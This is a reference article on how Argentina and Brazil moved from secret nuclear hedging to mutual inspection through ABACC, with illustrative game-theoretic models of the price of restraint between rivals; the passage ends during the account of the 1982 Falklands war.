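# Argentina and Brazil's mutual nuclear renunciation and the price of restraint between rivals

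## The rivalry and the two nuclear programmes

Argentina and Brazil, the two largest countries in South America, have competed to lead the continent for most of their history. In the 1970s both were under military rule and both wanted to make their own nuclear fuel. Neither would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, forgo nuclear weapons. Each worked in secret on enriching uranium, which can be used for reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. In 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends specialists from each country to inspect the other's plants. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, describes it as still the only two-country nuclear inspectorate in the world. By 1998 both countries had also joined the NPT.

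Rivals do not usually let each other's engineers into plants that could make bomb material. Argentina and Brazil did, although no third party paid either of them a large sum to do so. One explanation is that each country gave up the option of a bomb because the other did, and that each gave up less by promising because its neighbour had promised too. If so, the case should interest other rivals with a dangerous technology between them, including the governments and companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). Whether the explanation holds depends on what the two countries had built, how near a weapon they were, how much they feared each other and how hard outsiders were pressing them.

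### Bomb material and the rules around it

A fission bomb needs between a few kilograms and a few tens of kilograms of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Getting that material is the hard part, and there are two ways to do it.

One way to make material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same technology can produce both, because an operator can pass reactor-grade uranium through more stages to enrich it further. More than half of the work of reaching bomb grade is done by the time the uranium is suitable for a reactor. Argentina chose gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a corrosive uranium gas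 through a long series of porous membranes that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Brazil's navy chose centrifuges, which use fast-spinning rotors to throw the heavier molecules outwards.

The other way is to make plutonium, which forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. In a step called reprocessing, technicians cut up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically separate the plutonium. The plutonium can then be used in reactor fuel or a bomb.

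Both routes use plants that also have ordinary civilian purposes, so a government can assemble most of what it would need for a weapon without deciding to build one. This strategy, known as hedging, can benefit the government. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falkland's Defeat* (1982), US intelligence agencies thought Argentina's most likely course was to separate plutonium openly, with inspectors present, stockpile it, and gain diplomatically from appearing able to build weapons at short notice.

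Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit a plant's records of nuclear material, seal containers, mount cameras and visit in person to confirm that nobody has diverted material to explosives. "Full-scope" safeguards cover every nuclear plant in a country, including those it built for itself, and the NPT requires them of its non-nuclear members. Outside the NPT, a supplier might ask for safeguards only on what it had sold. Argentina and Brazil accepted these narrower safeguards but refused full-scope ones. A reactor bought from West Germany therefore came under IAEA safeguards, but a plant that local engineers had designed and built could operate without them.

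In negotiating the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967, Argentina and Brazil insisted on keeping the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning blasts for civil engineering, such as digging a canal or a harbour. This left a loophole, because the device used is physically a bomb. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports that Argentina signed the treaty without ratifying it, and that Brazil ratified it but would follow it only once every other country in the region had joined. Dunlap writes that neither country ratified it, but on both accounts the treaty bound neither. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, both governments kept the peaceful-explosion option open after civilians returned to power in the mid-1980s.

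### The neighbours and the river

Argentina and Brazil had not fought on opposite sides of a war since 1828, but their armed forces still planned for one. For *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) brought retired officials from both countries together with the declassified cables those officials had written. They describe two military establishments with contingency plans for war and security doctrines that named the other side as a major potential threat. The two countries had little contact that might have eased the rivalry. Trade was modest, no major joint committees existed, and no Brazilian president visited Argentina between 1935 and 1980. An Argentine president visited Brasília in 1972, but the trip produced declarations of friendship without settling anything.

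He had failed to settle a dispute over the Paraná river, which runs south out of Brazil, along the border with Paraguay and into Argentina. From 1966 Brazil and Paraguay planned an enormous hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, less than ten miles from Argentine territory, and in 1973 they signed a treaty to build it. Argentina wanted its own dam downstream at Corpus, and the height of the water at one site affected how much power the other could generate. Brazil's economy was then growing at close to 10 per cent a year and Argentina's was not, so the Argentine press and political class saw the dam as a bid for dominance. The two countries' delegations fought over it for years at the United Nations and in other international bodies.

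In nuclear matters, it was Brazil that envied Argentina. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who worked in the Brazilian foreign minister's office in the 1970s, later recalled a feeling among Brazilians that Argentina was ahead.

The river dispute ended in October 1979, when the military governments of Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement on the water levels. Seven months later President João Figueiredo of Brazil, a general who had spent part of his childhood in Argentina, flew to Buenos Aires and signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement. Diplomats from both sides have said that no such agreement was possible while the dispute over Itaipu was unresolved. The nuclear programmes were sensitive, but they involved no dispute over borders or flooded land.

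### Reactors from abroad

Argentina's lead came as much from steady leadership as from money. Its atomic energy commission, the CNEA, was founded in 1950 and had four heads in its first two decades, while the country went through sixteen presidents. The commission started its first research reactor in 1958 with American equipment, then designed and built four more over the next 13 years. In 1968 it ordered a power reactor, Atucha I, from the West German firm Siemens. By the time Atucha I was completed in 1974, the commission employed about 600 nuclear scientists and 1,000 technicians, according to a 1982 US estimate.

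Argentina deliberately chose a reactor that burns natural uranium for Atucha I. CNEA officials believed that enrichment was beyond a country like theirs, and a reactor that needed enriched fuel would have left them dependent on whoever sold it. Argentina also had plenty of uranium in the ground. The drawback was that the reactor needed heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, to slow down neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Heavy water is hard to make, and exporters watch it closely because reactors of this type are good producers of plutonium. A second natural-uranium station, the Canadian-designed Embalse, opened in 1983.

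Brazil took the opposite course from Argentina and regretted it. Its nuclear work was scattered across ministries, institutes and the armed forces. In the late 1960s its military rulers dropped a promising domestic reactor effort in favour of Angra I, a power station from the American company Westinghouse. Angra I depended on enriched uranium from the United States, and in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew its guarantee of that fuel.

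Brazil responded with the largest nuclear purchase any developing country had attempted. Under a 1975 agreement, West Germany was to supply up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, all under safeguards, and to teach Brazilians how to build and run them. Ten years later, little of the plan survived. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals* (1985) put the cost of completing it at close to $40 billion, more than six times the original figure. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected, and the enrichment plant relied on an unproven method, the jet nozzle, that turned out to be very expensive. The new civilian government kept the two reactors already under construction and in effect cancelled the other six.

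### The suppliers tighten the rules

Brazil had done little to prompt the American fuel cut-off of 1974. In May of that year, India set off a nuclear device using plutonium made in a Canadian-designed reactor with American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful, but exporting governments concluded that their own sales had made it possible.

Several of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on limits. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, traces the group to secret meetings that the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, organised in London from 1974, and which became public in 1977. The members listed equipment and materials that they would export only under safeguards. Argentina and Brazil resented the group while trying to join it.

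Jimmy Carter had campaigned for the US presidency partly against the German sale to Brazil. As president, he pressed Bonn to withhold the sensitive parts, enrichment and reprocessing. Spektor writes that Carter succeeded, but the denial cannot have been complete, because the 1985 US estimate still lists a German-designed enrichment plant among Brazil's unfinished projects. In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred American nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons that would not put all its plants under safeguards. From March 1980 the same condition applied to existing customers. Washington also withheld low-enriched uranium that Argentina needed for its first nuclear export, a research reactor it was selling to Peru.

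Other sellers were easier to deal with. When Argentina sought a third power reactor, Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards and West Germany asked for less. US analysts had no doubt that this was why West Germany got the contract. A Swiss firm sold Argentina a heavy-water plant. China, then outside the NPT, sold heavy water to Argentina and enriched uranium to Brazil.

The policy of denial raised costs and caused delays without closing off supply. Mallea and colleagues find that both governments also responded, without coordinating, by expanding enrichment work at home and concealing some of it. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at the CNEA from 1979, said that Argentina took up gaseous diffusion because of Carter. The same pressure gave the two countries a shared grievance. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat of the period, remembered them as co-defendants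 before the rest of the world. How much this contributed to the eventual renunciation is contested.

### The secret plants

Argentina's enrichment project began in June 1978, three months after Carter signed the act. The CNEA built it at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, some forty miles from Bariloche. The hardest problem was making membranes that could withstand the corrosive gas, a technique the United States kept classified. In February 1981 a pilot line of twenty stages enriched one gram of uranium. The commission told Brazil of its success before announcing it publicly in November 1983, three weeks before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took over from the generals. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) reports that US agencies already knew in 1981 of a secret nuclear site at Pilcaniyeu, though apparently not what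 it was for.

One gram was far too little for a supply of fuel, let alone a bomb. Two years after the announcement, CIA analysts (1985) credited Argentina with "at least a proof of principle" but did not expect the plant to be fully operational before 1987 or 1988. Its early output was a few tonnes of only slightly enriched uranium.

Argentina's plutonium work was at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires. The CNEA had run a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant there in the 1960s, and by 1982 it was building a larger one. By US figures, the new plant would process six tonnes of spent fuel a year and yield roughly 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so this was about two bombs' worth a year. Argentina regarded Ezeiza as a national facility that no inspector had a right to enter. However, the available fuel came from Atucha I and was under safeguards,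 and reprocessing it required West German consent. Freire Junior and colleagues note that none of the ambitious projects at Ezeiza was ever completed.

Brazil's disappointment with the German deal led to what Brazilians came to call the parallel programme, which ran alongside the official, inspected one but without any safeguards. The Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the decision to set up this secret civilian-military programme to 1978; according to other accounts, President Figueiredo approved it in 1979.

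Brazil's army, navy and air force ran separate nuclear programmes, each with its own laboratories, staff and budget. Spektor interprets the documents as showing that this arrangement reflected competition for scarce money rather than a grand design. The navy built centrifuges with the help of a civilian nuclear institute in São Paulo. It wanted fuel for submarine reactors and argued against building weapons. The air force began its own centrifuge work in 1979 and added laser enrichment in 1982. The army was responsible for a graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, and in November 1983 it created a special projects group next to its high-explosives proving ground. The civilian nuclear commission supported all three programmes.

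The navy got furthest. One obstacle was getting maraging steel, a very strong alloy that it needed for its centrifuge rotors after ordinary and stainless steel had failed. Brazil's national steelworks was reluctant to make the alloy because it had no other customer for it. The sources disagree about when the centrifuges first worked. Freire Junior and colleagues write that the navy's Aramar plant was operating in 1982, while Burr implies that the first successful enrichment came in 1986. They may partly be using different definitions, since running a single machine in a laboratory is much easier than running a series of linked ones, and in 1985 the navy was still testing a chain of only nine. In September 1987, Brazil publicly announced that it had enriched uranium.

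### How near to a bomb, and how afraid

According to the 1982 US estimate, Argentina might have a nuclear device by the end of 1987 if the government diverted safeguarded fuel from Atucha I. This was technically feasible, since as few as 15 spent fuel elements would be enough for a crude bomb and the IAEA's cameras over the storage ponds had sometimes failed. The analysts still thought it unlikely, because discovery would have ended Argentina's nuclear imports immediately. If the government used only plants without safeguards, they put the date at 1989 or 1990, assuming a new research reactor for which the CNEA had just cancelled the final preparations. They knew of no explosives testing of the kind a bomb design requires.

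That estimate came out weeks after Argentina had lost the Falklands war to Britain, a nuclear power. In June, the head of the CNEA, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, had told the IAEA's board that Argentina reserved the right to military uses of nuclear energy that no treaty forbade. He then said he meant submarines. US analysts said they were very uncertain about what Argentina would do next. By 1984, Burr reports, they had concluded that it had no programme to develop or test nuclear explosives.

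Brazil was further behind in hardware, and the evidence about its intentions is less clear. In the 1985 estimate, US analysts judged that the government had not decided to build weapons and could not have a device ready to test before 1990, even if it gave the order at once. Brazil had no plant making bomb-grade material. But the analysts also believed that parts of the military wanted the capability, and they had some evidence of theoretical work on spheres of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts at an air force site in the Cachimbo mountains, apparently for nuclear tests, which the government denied until 1990. That year the science minister disclosed that the armed forces had given the new president, Fernando Collor, a 50-page classified document with plans for nuclear weapons.

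Historians describe the two programmes differently, though the disagreement is partly over words. Dunlap writes in his doctoral dissertation that both countries had "early-stage weapons development programs". Burr thinks that US intelligence probably overstated Brazil's interest in a weapon, and Spektor says that the officers who favoured one never won political support. Nobody has shown that either government decided to build a bomb, and hedging seems a fair description of both programmes. It fits Brazil less well, because Brazil's test shaft had no use in making reactor fuel.

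Scholars also disagree about how much the two countries feared each other. Spektor sorts earlier writers into two camps. The first saw a security dilemma, in which steps that each side takes for its own safety alarm the other and provoke a similar response, so each country built up its nuclear capability as insurance against the other's. The second accepts that there was suspicion and war planning, but holds that fear of the neighbour never outweighed a shared resentment of the nuclear rules. Newer research tends to support the second view. Participants in the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) joined Brazilian colleagues in interviewing the former negotiators, and the project's researchers concluded that the rivalry was political and never became nuclear.

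That may go slightly too far. Retired diplomats have reasons to remember the relationship as smooth, and Mallea and colleagues, who ran the same interviews, warn that the documents show a bumpier one than the witnesses described. US analysts judged in the 1985 estimate that Argentina's announcement about Pilcaniyeu had "greatly spurred" the Brazilians, and that some Brazilian officers thought Argentina already had a bomb or could build one. In October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Suspicion was probably real in parts of both armed forces but fairly weak among the people who set policy. Spektor found officials in Brasília who considered the possibility of an Argentine explosive and felt no urgency about it.

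The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Latin American governments agree the Treaty of Tlatelolco; Argentina and Brazil avoid being bound by it |
| May 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device, and exporters start to tighten their rules |
| June 1975 | Brazil signs its nuclear agreement with West Germany |
| January 1977 | Argentina and Brazil issue a first joint call for nuclear cooperation |
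| March 1978 | Carter signs the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act |
| October 1979 | Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle the Itaipu dispute |
| May 1980 | Argentina and Brazil sign their first nuclear cooperation agreement |
| November 1983 | Argentina announces that it can enrich uranium |
| November 1985 | Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney sign a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Iguaçu |
| September 1987 | Brazil announces that it can enrich uranium |
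| November 1990 | Presidents Menem and Collor commit to a common nuclear policy with mutual inspections |
| 1991 | The two countries create ABACC in July and sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in December |
| 1994 | The safeguards agreement enters into force, and both countries accept Tlatelolco in full |
| 1998 | Brazil joins the NPT, three years after Argentina |

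## How a rival's restraint changes the price of one's own

Fear is a large part of what makes a weapons option hard to give up, so it matters how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other. Some benefits of a nuclear programme, such as fuel, trained engineers and more bargaining power with foreign suppliers, don't depend on what a state's neighbours do. These are the programme's absolute value. The rest is positional value, which depends on whether the rival has the capability too, since a state gains an advantage if it alone has it and is in danger if only its rival does. The price of renunciation is the smallest compensation that would leave a state no worse off for giving the capability up. A rival's promise to renounce can remove much of the danger, so the price should be lower when both states renounce than when only one does.

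Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum that applies this reasoning to railways. Britain and Russia were each considering a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable expense. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would be no better off despite the expense. The memorandum recommended building, since the worst outcome for Britain was a Russian railway and no British one. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building, which would have saved Britain the money.

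### The price alone and the price together

The model that follows is an illustration made for this reference, not a measurement. Nobody knows what a bomb option was worth in Buenos Aires or Brasília, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Two identical states each choose whether to pursue a capability or forgo it. Six quantities matter:

- A is the absolute value of the capability.
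- C is the cost of pursuing it, including any sanctions.
- P is the extra gain from having it alone.
- L is the loss to a state if only its rival has it.
- q is the chance that a rival which has promised restraint cheats without anyone noticing.
- d is the chance that someone catches a state's own cheating in time for the rival to catch up.

The payoffs to one of the two states are these.

| | Rival pursues | Rival forgoes |
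|---|---|---|
| State pursues | A − C | A − C + P |
| State forgoes | −L | 0 |

If both states are pursuing the capability, each gets A − C. If one then renounces alone, its payoff becomes −L. The price of renouncing is the difference, (A − C) − (−L), or A − C + L.

If both states promise to renounce, a state that keeps its word gets 0 when the rival is honest and −L when the rival cheats undetected. Its average payoff is −qL, so the price of restraint is A − C + qL. The rival's promise lowers that price by (1 − q)L. The reduction is larger when being left behind is more dangerous and when the promise is easier to trust.

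Now let A = 3, C = 4, P = 2 and L = 10. The programme costs slightly more than it is worth in itself, but being the only state without one would be very bad. Renouncing alone has a price of 3 − 4 + 10 = 9. Renouncing together with a perfectly trustworthy rival has a price of −1, so the state gains from the deal without compensation. If the chance of undetected cheating, q, is 0.2, the price rises to 1, and the state would want compensation again. It breaks even at q = 0.1, where the expected loss from being deceived equals what it would save by ending its programme.

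The price is negative only because C is larger than A. If the programme cost 2 instead of 4, the price of renouncing with an honest rival would be 1. Mutual restraint can bring the price down to A − C but no further, so giving up a programme that was worth having for its own sake would still have a positive price. What the two programmes were worth to their governments has to be judged from the evidence on what each country gave up and kept. The price is also higher for a state that starts as the only one with the capability, because it gives up P as well. In the example, its price is 1 even if the rival is completely honest.

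The formula is slightly too optimistic because it treats a rival that cheats and gets caught in time as if it had kept its word. The two states would actually be back in a competition in which each loses 1.

### Whether a state would keep its word

A state has a reason to sign an agreement if it gives up little by restraining itself. But it might do even better by cheating while its rival complies, so whether to comply is a separate decision.

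A state that keeps its promise to an honest rival gets 0. If it cheats, there is a chance d that someone catches it in time, in which case the rival restarts its own programme and both end up with A − C. Otherwise only the cheat has the capability, and it gets A − C + P. Its average payoff from cheating is A − C + (1 − d)P, and it keeps its promise only if this is no more than 0. With the numbers above, −1 + 2(1 − d) has to be 0 or less, so d has to be at least 0.5. Inspectors do not need to catch every cheat, but they need to catch cheating early, since a discovery after the cheat has secured its lead does not count towards d.

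The rival makes the same calculation, so q depends on d. Suppose inspection catches only 40 per cent of cheating in time. A rival with these payoffs would cheat and get away with it 60 per cent of the time, so the price of mutual renunciation would be −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5. Once d is above 0.5, the same rival has no reason to cheat, and q depends only on the chance that it wants the capability more than it lets on.

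A state could meet both thresholds, with q below 0.1 and d above 0.5, and still break its promise. If it has doubts about its rival, it has a second motive for cheating, which is to avoid being the one left behind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of game-theoretic models of conflict, give a rule for this. They set the payoff from mutual peace at 1 and from mutual conflict at 0. A state that acts aggressively towards a peaceful rival gets g, and a state that is peaceful towards an aggressive rival gets −l. Provided g is less than 1, a state that prefers peace will act peacefully only if it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive rival is at most

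(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

Adding 1 to every payoff in the worked example puts it in this form, with l = 9 and g = 2(1 − d). If inspectors are certain to catch the state's own cheating (d = 1), the cutoff is 1/10, the same as the break-even point found above. If d is 0.75, the cutoff falls to about 0.05. At d = 0.5, inspection is just good enough to deter a state that fully trusts its rival, but the cutoff is zero, so the slightest doubt makes the state cheat. Actual rivals do not trust each other fully, so they need better inspection than this.

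Doubt on one side is also enough to make both sides arm. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a state with no worries about its rival will still arm if it knows that the rival distrusts it, because it expects the rival to arm out of fear.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

International relations scholars usually discuss this problem with two games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, players face temptation as well as fear, because each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If they play only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end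 up worse off than if both had cooperated.

In the model, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both require C to be larger than A, so that both states prefer mutual restraint to an expensive competition. Both also require L to be larger than C − A, so that being left behind is worse than competing. The games differ in P, the gain from having the capability alone. If P is larger than C − A, a state gains by cheating an honest rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If P is smaller, the game is a stag hunt.

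| Values | Game | If each state chooses once, without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A > C | Deadlock | Both pursue, and neither would prefer mutual restraint |
| C > A, P > C − A, L > C − A | Prisoner's dilemma | Both pursue, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| C > A, P < C − A, L > C − A | Stag hunt | Both can forgo if they trust each other enough; otherwise both pursue |
| C > A, P > C − A, L < C − A | Chicken | Each wants to be the only one pursuing, but would rather forgo than compete |
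| C > A, P < C − A, L < C − A | Harmony | Each forgoes, whatever the other does |

The worked example starts as a prisoner's dilemma because P is 2 and C − A is 1. With P = 0.5 it would be a stag hunt. Inspection has much the same effect as lowering P, because a cheat can expect only (1 − d)P. Above d = 0.5 the temptation is gone and the remaining problem is trust. This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee restraint, because two states in a stag hunt can go on competing indefinitely if each expects the other to.

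Jervis observes that in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side would give up its power to defect "if others were similarly restrained", but would want to keep it if they were not. He also notes that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when the players expect to meet repeatedly, as neighbouring countries do, because defecting is no longer the only rational choice.

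*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists should study how states enforce agreements when no higher authority can. The objection has some force against the model used here, which reduces years of bargaining and inspection to a single choice and two probabilities. The model is useful mainly for distinguishing reasons for restraint that would look the same from outside.

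### When the rival was never very dangerous

If L is 1 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, renouncing alone has a price of 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Renouncing with an honest rival still has a price of −1. The rival's promise therefore lowers the price by 1, rather than by 10 as before.

The two cases look the same to an outsider who sees only the final agreement. In both, the rivals renounce together, each comes out ahead by 1, and no third party is worse off. In the first case, each state avoided a loss because the other renounced too, whereas in the second the rivalry had never been very dangerous and either state could have stopped alone at no loss. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what each state would have done if the other had refused. The evidence on that for Argentina and Brazil needs to be weighed separately, but historians who disagree over how far the two countries feared each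 other are in effect disagreeing about L.

A small L also makes trust less important. With L = 1, the price would be 0 even for a state certain that its rival would cheat undetected. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. He argues that a state that can survive being cheated need not arm on suspicion and can wait to see what the other side does.

Governments may not know how large L is, so their decisions depend on how large leaders believe it to be. People looking at the same weapon can disagree about this. When American officials argued over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

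### Relative gains

P and L both describe how a state fares compared with its rival, and scholars of international relations argued for years over how much states care about this. A state concerned only with absolute gains asks whether an agreement leaves it better off, while one concerned with relative gains also asks whether the other side gains more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states care about relative gains, against liberal scholars who were more hopeful about international institutions. He proposed a coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, which reduces what an outcome is worth to a state when its rival does better.

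Suppose each state in the worked example, with L back at 10, adds half of any lead over its rival to its own payoff and subtracts half of any shortfall. There is no gap when both pursue or both forgo, so the price of renouncing with an honest rival is still −1. But a state that forgoes alone gets −10 while its rival gets 1, and half of that gap of 11 lowers its payoff to −15.5. This raises the price of renouncing alone from 9 to 14.5. The value of having the capability alone also rises, from 1 to 6.5, so inspectors would have to catch cheating about 87 per cent of the time to deter it. On these numbers, concern about relative position leaves mutual renunciation as attractive as before but makes it much harder to maintain.

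Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when there are only two states. It matters much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Since Argentina and Brazil were two states, theirs was one of the harder cases he considered.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, and that there is no need to assume they have a taste for being ahead. If he is right, the extra coefficient probably counts the same worry twice, since L already includes the harm a rival could do with its lead. His approach also makes L easier to investigate, since one can look for disputed borders, war plans and weapons within range, while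 a taste for being ahead would be hard to observe.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains.

### Trust

The remaining quantity, q, raises the question of how a state can come to believe a rival it has long suspected. Words help little, because a state that planned to cheat would say the same things as one that did not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines costly signals, which are gestures that carry risk or expense for the state making them. He finds that these gestures can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.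 Laboratory experiments by Yoder and Haynes support the general direction of his theory.

Two states that distrust each other too much to cooperate in a single round may begin to cooperate if there is a second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why with a two-round game of Kydd's. A state that cooperates in the first round learns whether its rival is trustworthy, so it knows whether to keep cooperating or protect itself in the second. That information is worth some risk. Jervis similarly recommends splitting one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct as it goes and loses little if the other defects.

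Gestures can also fail if the other side misreads them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that moving in turn favours peace if the more trusting side goes first and the other side rarely mistakes a peaceful step for a hostile one (less than 5 per cent of the time in the worked example with d = 0.75). The outcome also depends on whether a state knows that its rival has misread it. If both sides see the same signals, two peaceful states that keep interacting eventually learn to trust each other. If each sees only its own signals, a state that meets with hostility cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or reacting to a misunderstanding, and the two can get stuck in a conflict that neither wants. Inspectors who report the same findings to both governments would reduce that danger.

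None of this requires the two sides to be friends. Schelling (1960) argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, during the Cold War, that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy. But q can fall only so far. Jervis points out that leaders who are sincerely committed to an agreement cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection cannot rule out that a state will develop aggressive aims later, though inspection can provide some warning.

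## How the two governments built confidence before there were inspectors

Argentina and Brazil had no right to inspect each other's plants until the 1990s. For more than a decade before that, each judged the other by letters, declarations, guided tours and whatever its embassy could find out. Most of these gestures were easy to make, but a few exposed things that a government planning a bomb would have preferred to hide.

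Much of the evidence comes from three days in March 2012, when Mallea and colleagues questioned seven retired officials, four Brazilians and three Argentines, at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. The method, called critical oral history, lets historians challenge officials' memories with diplomatic cables. The team interviewed the officials separately beforehand and gave them a briefing book of about 200 pages. During the sessions, researchers sent the moderator follow-up questions electronically. Former negotiators had held similar meetings since 1989, but without using the cables.

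The editors warn that the witnesses made cooperation sound smoother than it was. The witnesses had a reason to do so, since both foreign ministries present the arrangement as a success that nobody at home opposes and use it to resist more intrusive international controls. Their memories of being alarmed are therefore easier to believe than their memories of being calm.

### An American proposal and a military agreement

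In January 1977 the two governments issued a joint call for nuclear cooperation, and officials from their nuclear commissions began technical exchanges. A month later Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's commission, publicly supported Brazil's purchase of German reactors, which Washington was trying to stop. Oscar Camilión, the Argentine ambassador in Brasília, told a Brazilian magazine in early 1978 that Argentina saw no military purpose in the deal. Both men passed up a chance to help block Brazil's programme. Camilión told the 2012 meeting that the German deal had caused little surprise in Argentina, but his government had expressed concern about it to the West German embassy in June 1975.

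The idea of mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois. In August 1977 he travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília to propose that the two countries inspect each other's plants and jointly renounce nuclear explosives. They would do this outside the NPT, which both rejected, and he argued that the arrangement would ease suspicion in Washington and elsewhere. The *Washington Post* published the plan in September. Findley then presented it in person to Argentina's president, General Jorge Videla, and to Brazil's vice-president when both were in Washington for the signing of the Panama Canal treaties.

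Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the plan at once. Argentina's foreign minister was hopeful about it, and Argentine officials returned to the idea repeatedly in later years. Accepting it in 1977 would probably have exposed less than accepting it later, since neither country yet had a secret enrichment plant. But President Ernesto Geisel of Brazil had decided in 1974 that nuclear talks with Argentina must wait until the river dispute was over, and Brazil found it hard to welcome any American proposal while Carter was attacking the German deal. As pressure failed and the CIA reported no weapons programme in either country, American officials came to think that mutual inspection might be enough assurance. The United States later helped pay for the joint training of Argentine and Brazilian specialists.

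In November 1977 Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, got Argentina to agree in principle to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and postpone its reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same. Vance then went to Brasília but failed to get an agreement, and in February 1979 Argentina started building the plant.

When Brazil suggested in August 1979 that nuclear cooperation go on the agenda, it was now Argentina that insisted on dealing with the river dispute first. The two countries, both still ruled by generals, settled that dispute in October. Castro Madero took a proposal to Brazil in January 1980. He expected American pressure to grow, and thought only visible cooperation would persuade foreigners that neither country had a military programme. Roberto Ornstein, his head of international affairs, recalled strong resistance from parts of both armies. The two presidents overrode it, which was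 easier because they were military men themselves.

The agreement they signed in May 1980 came with four industrial projects:

- Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium for a year, then renewed the loan. Brazil paid the interest in uranium.
- Argentina offered to sell a process for extracting uranium from ore. Its geologists then studied the Brazilian deposit and told Brazil that the process would not work there.
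- A Brazilian state company made the base of the reactor vessel for Atucha II, Argentina's third power station, after Argentina had pressed a reluctant Siemens to allow it.
- Argentina was to supply metal tubes for the fuel of Brazil's Angra I reactor. Nobody had consulted the utility that ran Angra I, and it refused to test them.

Ornstein described all this in detail, but at another point in the meeting he said that the 1980 agreements had never produced anything concrete. That seems too harsh, given the uranium loan and the reactor vessel. But the agreement provided very little information about weapons. It did not cover the secret enrichment work that both countries had begun, and Brazilian officials were surprised when they learned of Argentina's three years later.

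### The war and the letter

In April 1982, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, Brazil's intelligence services concluded that they could not tell whether Argentina had the means or the will to build a nuclear device, despite two years of official cooperation. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported Argentina's claim to the islands, and from July it represented Argentine interests in London. Rubens Ricupero, who then ran the Americas department of the Brazilian foreign ministry, remembered a hostile press and considerable hostility in the navy. He thought Brazil's conduct during the war did much to calm old suspicions in military circles.

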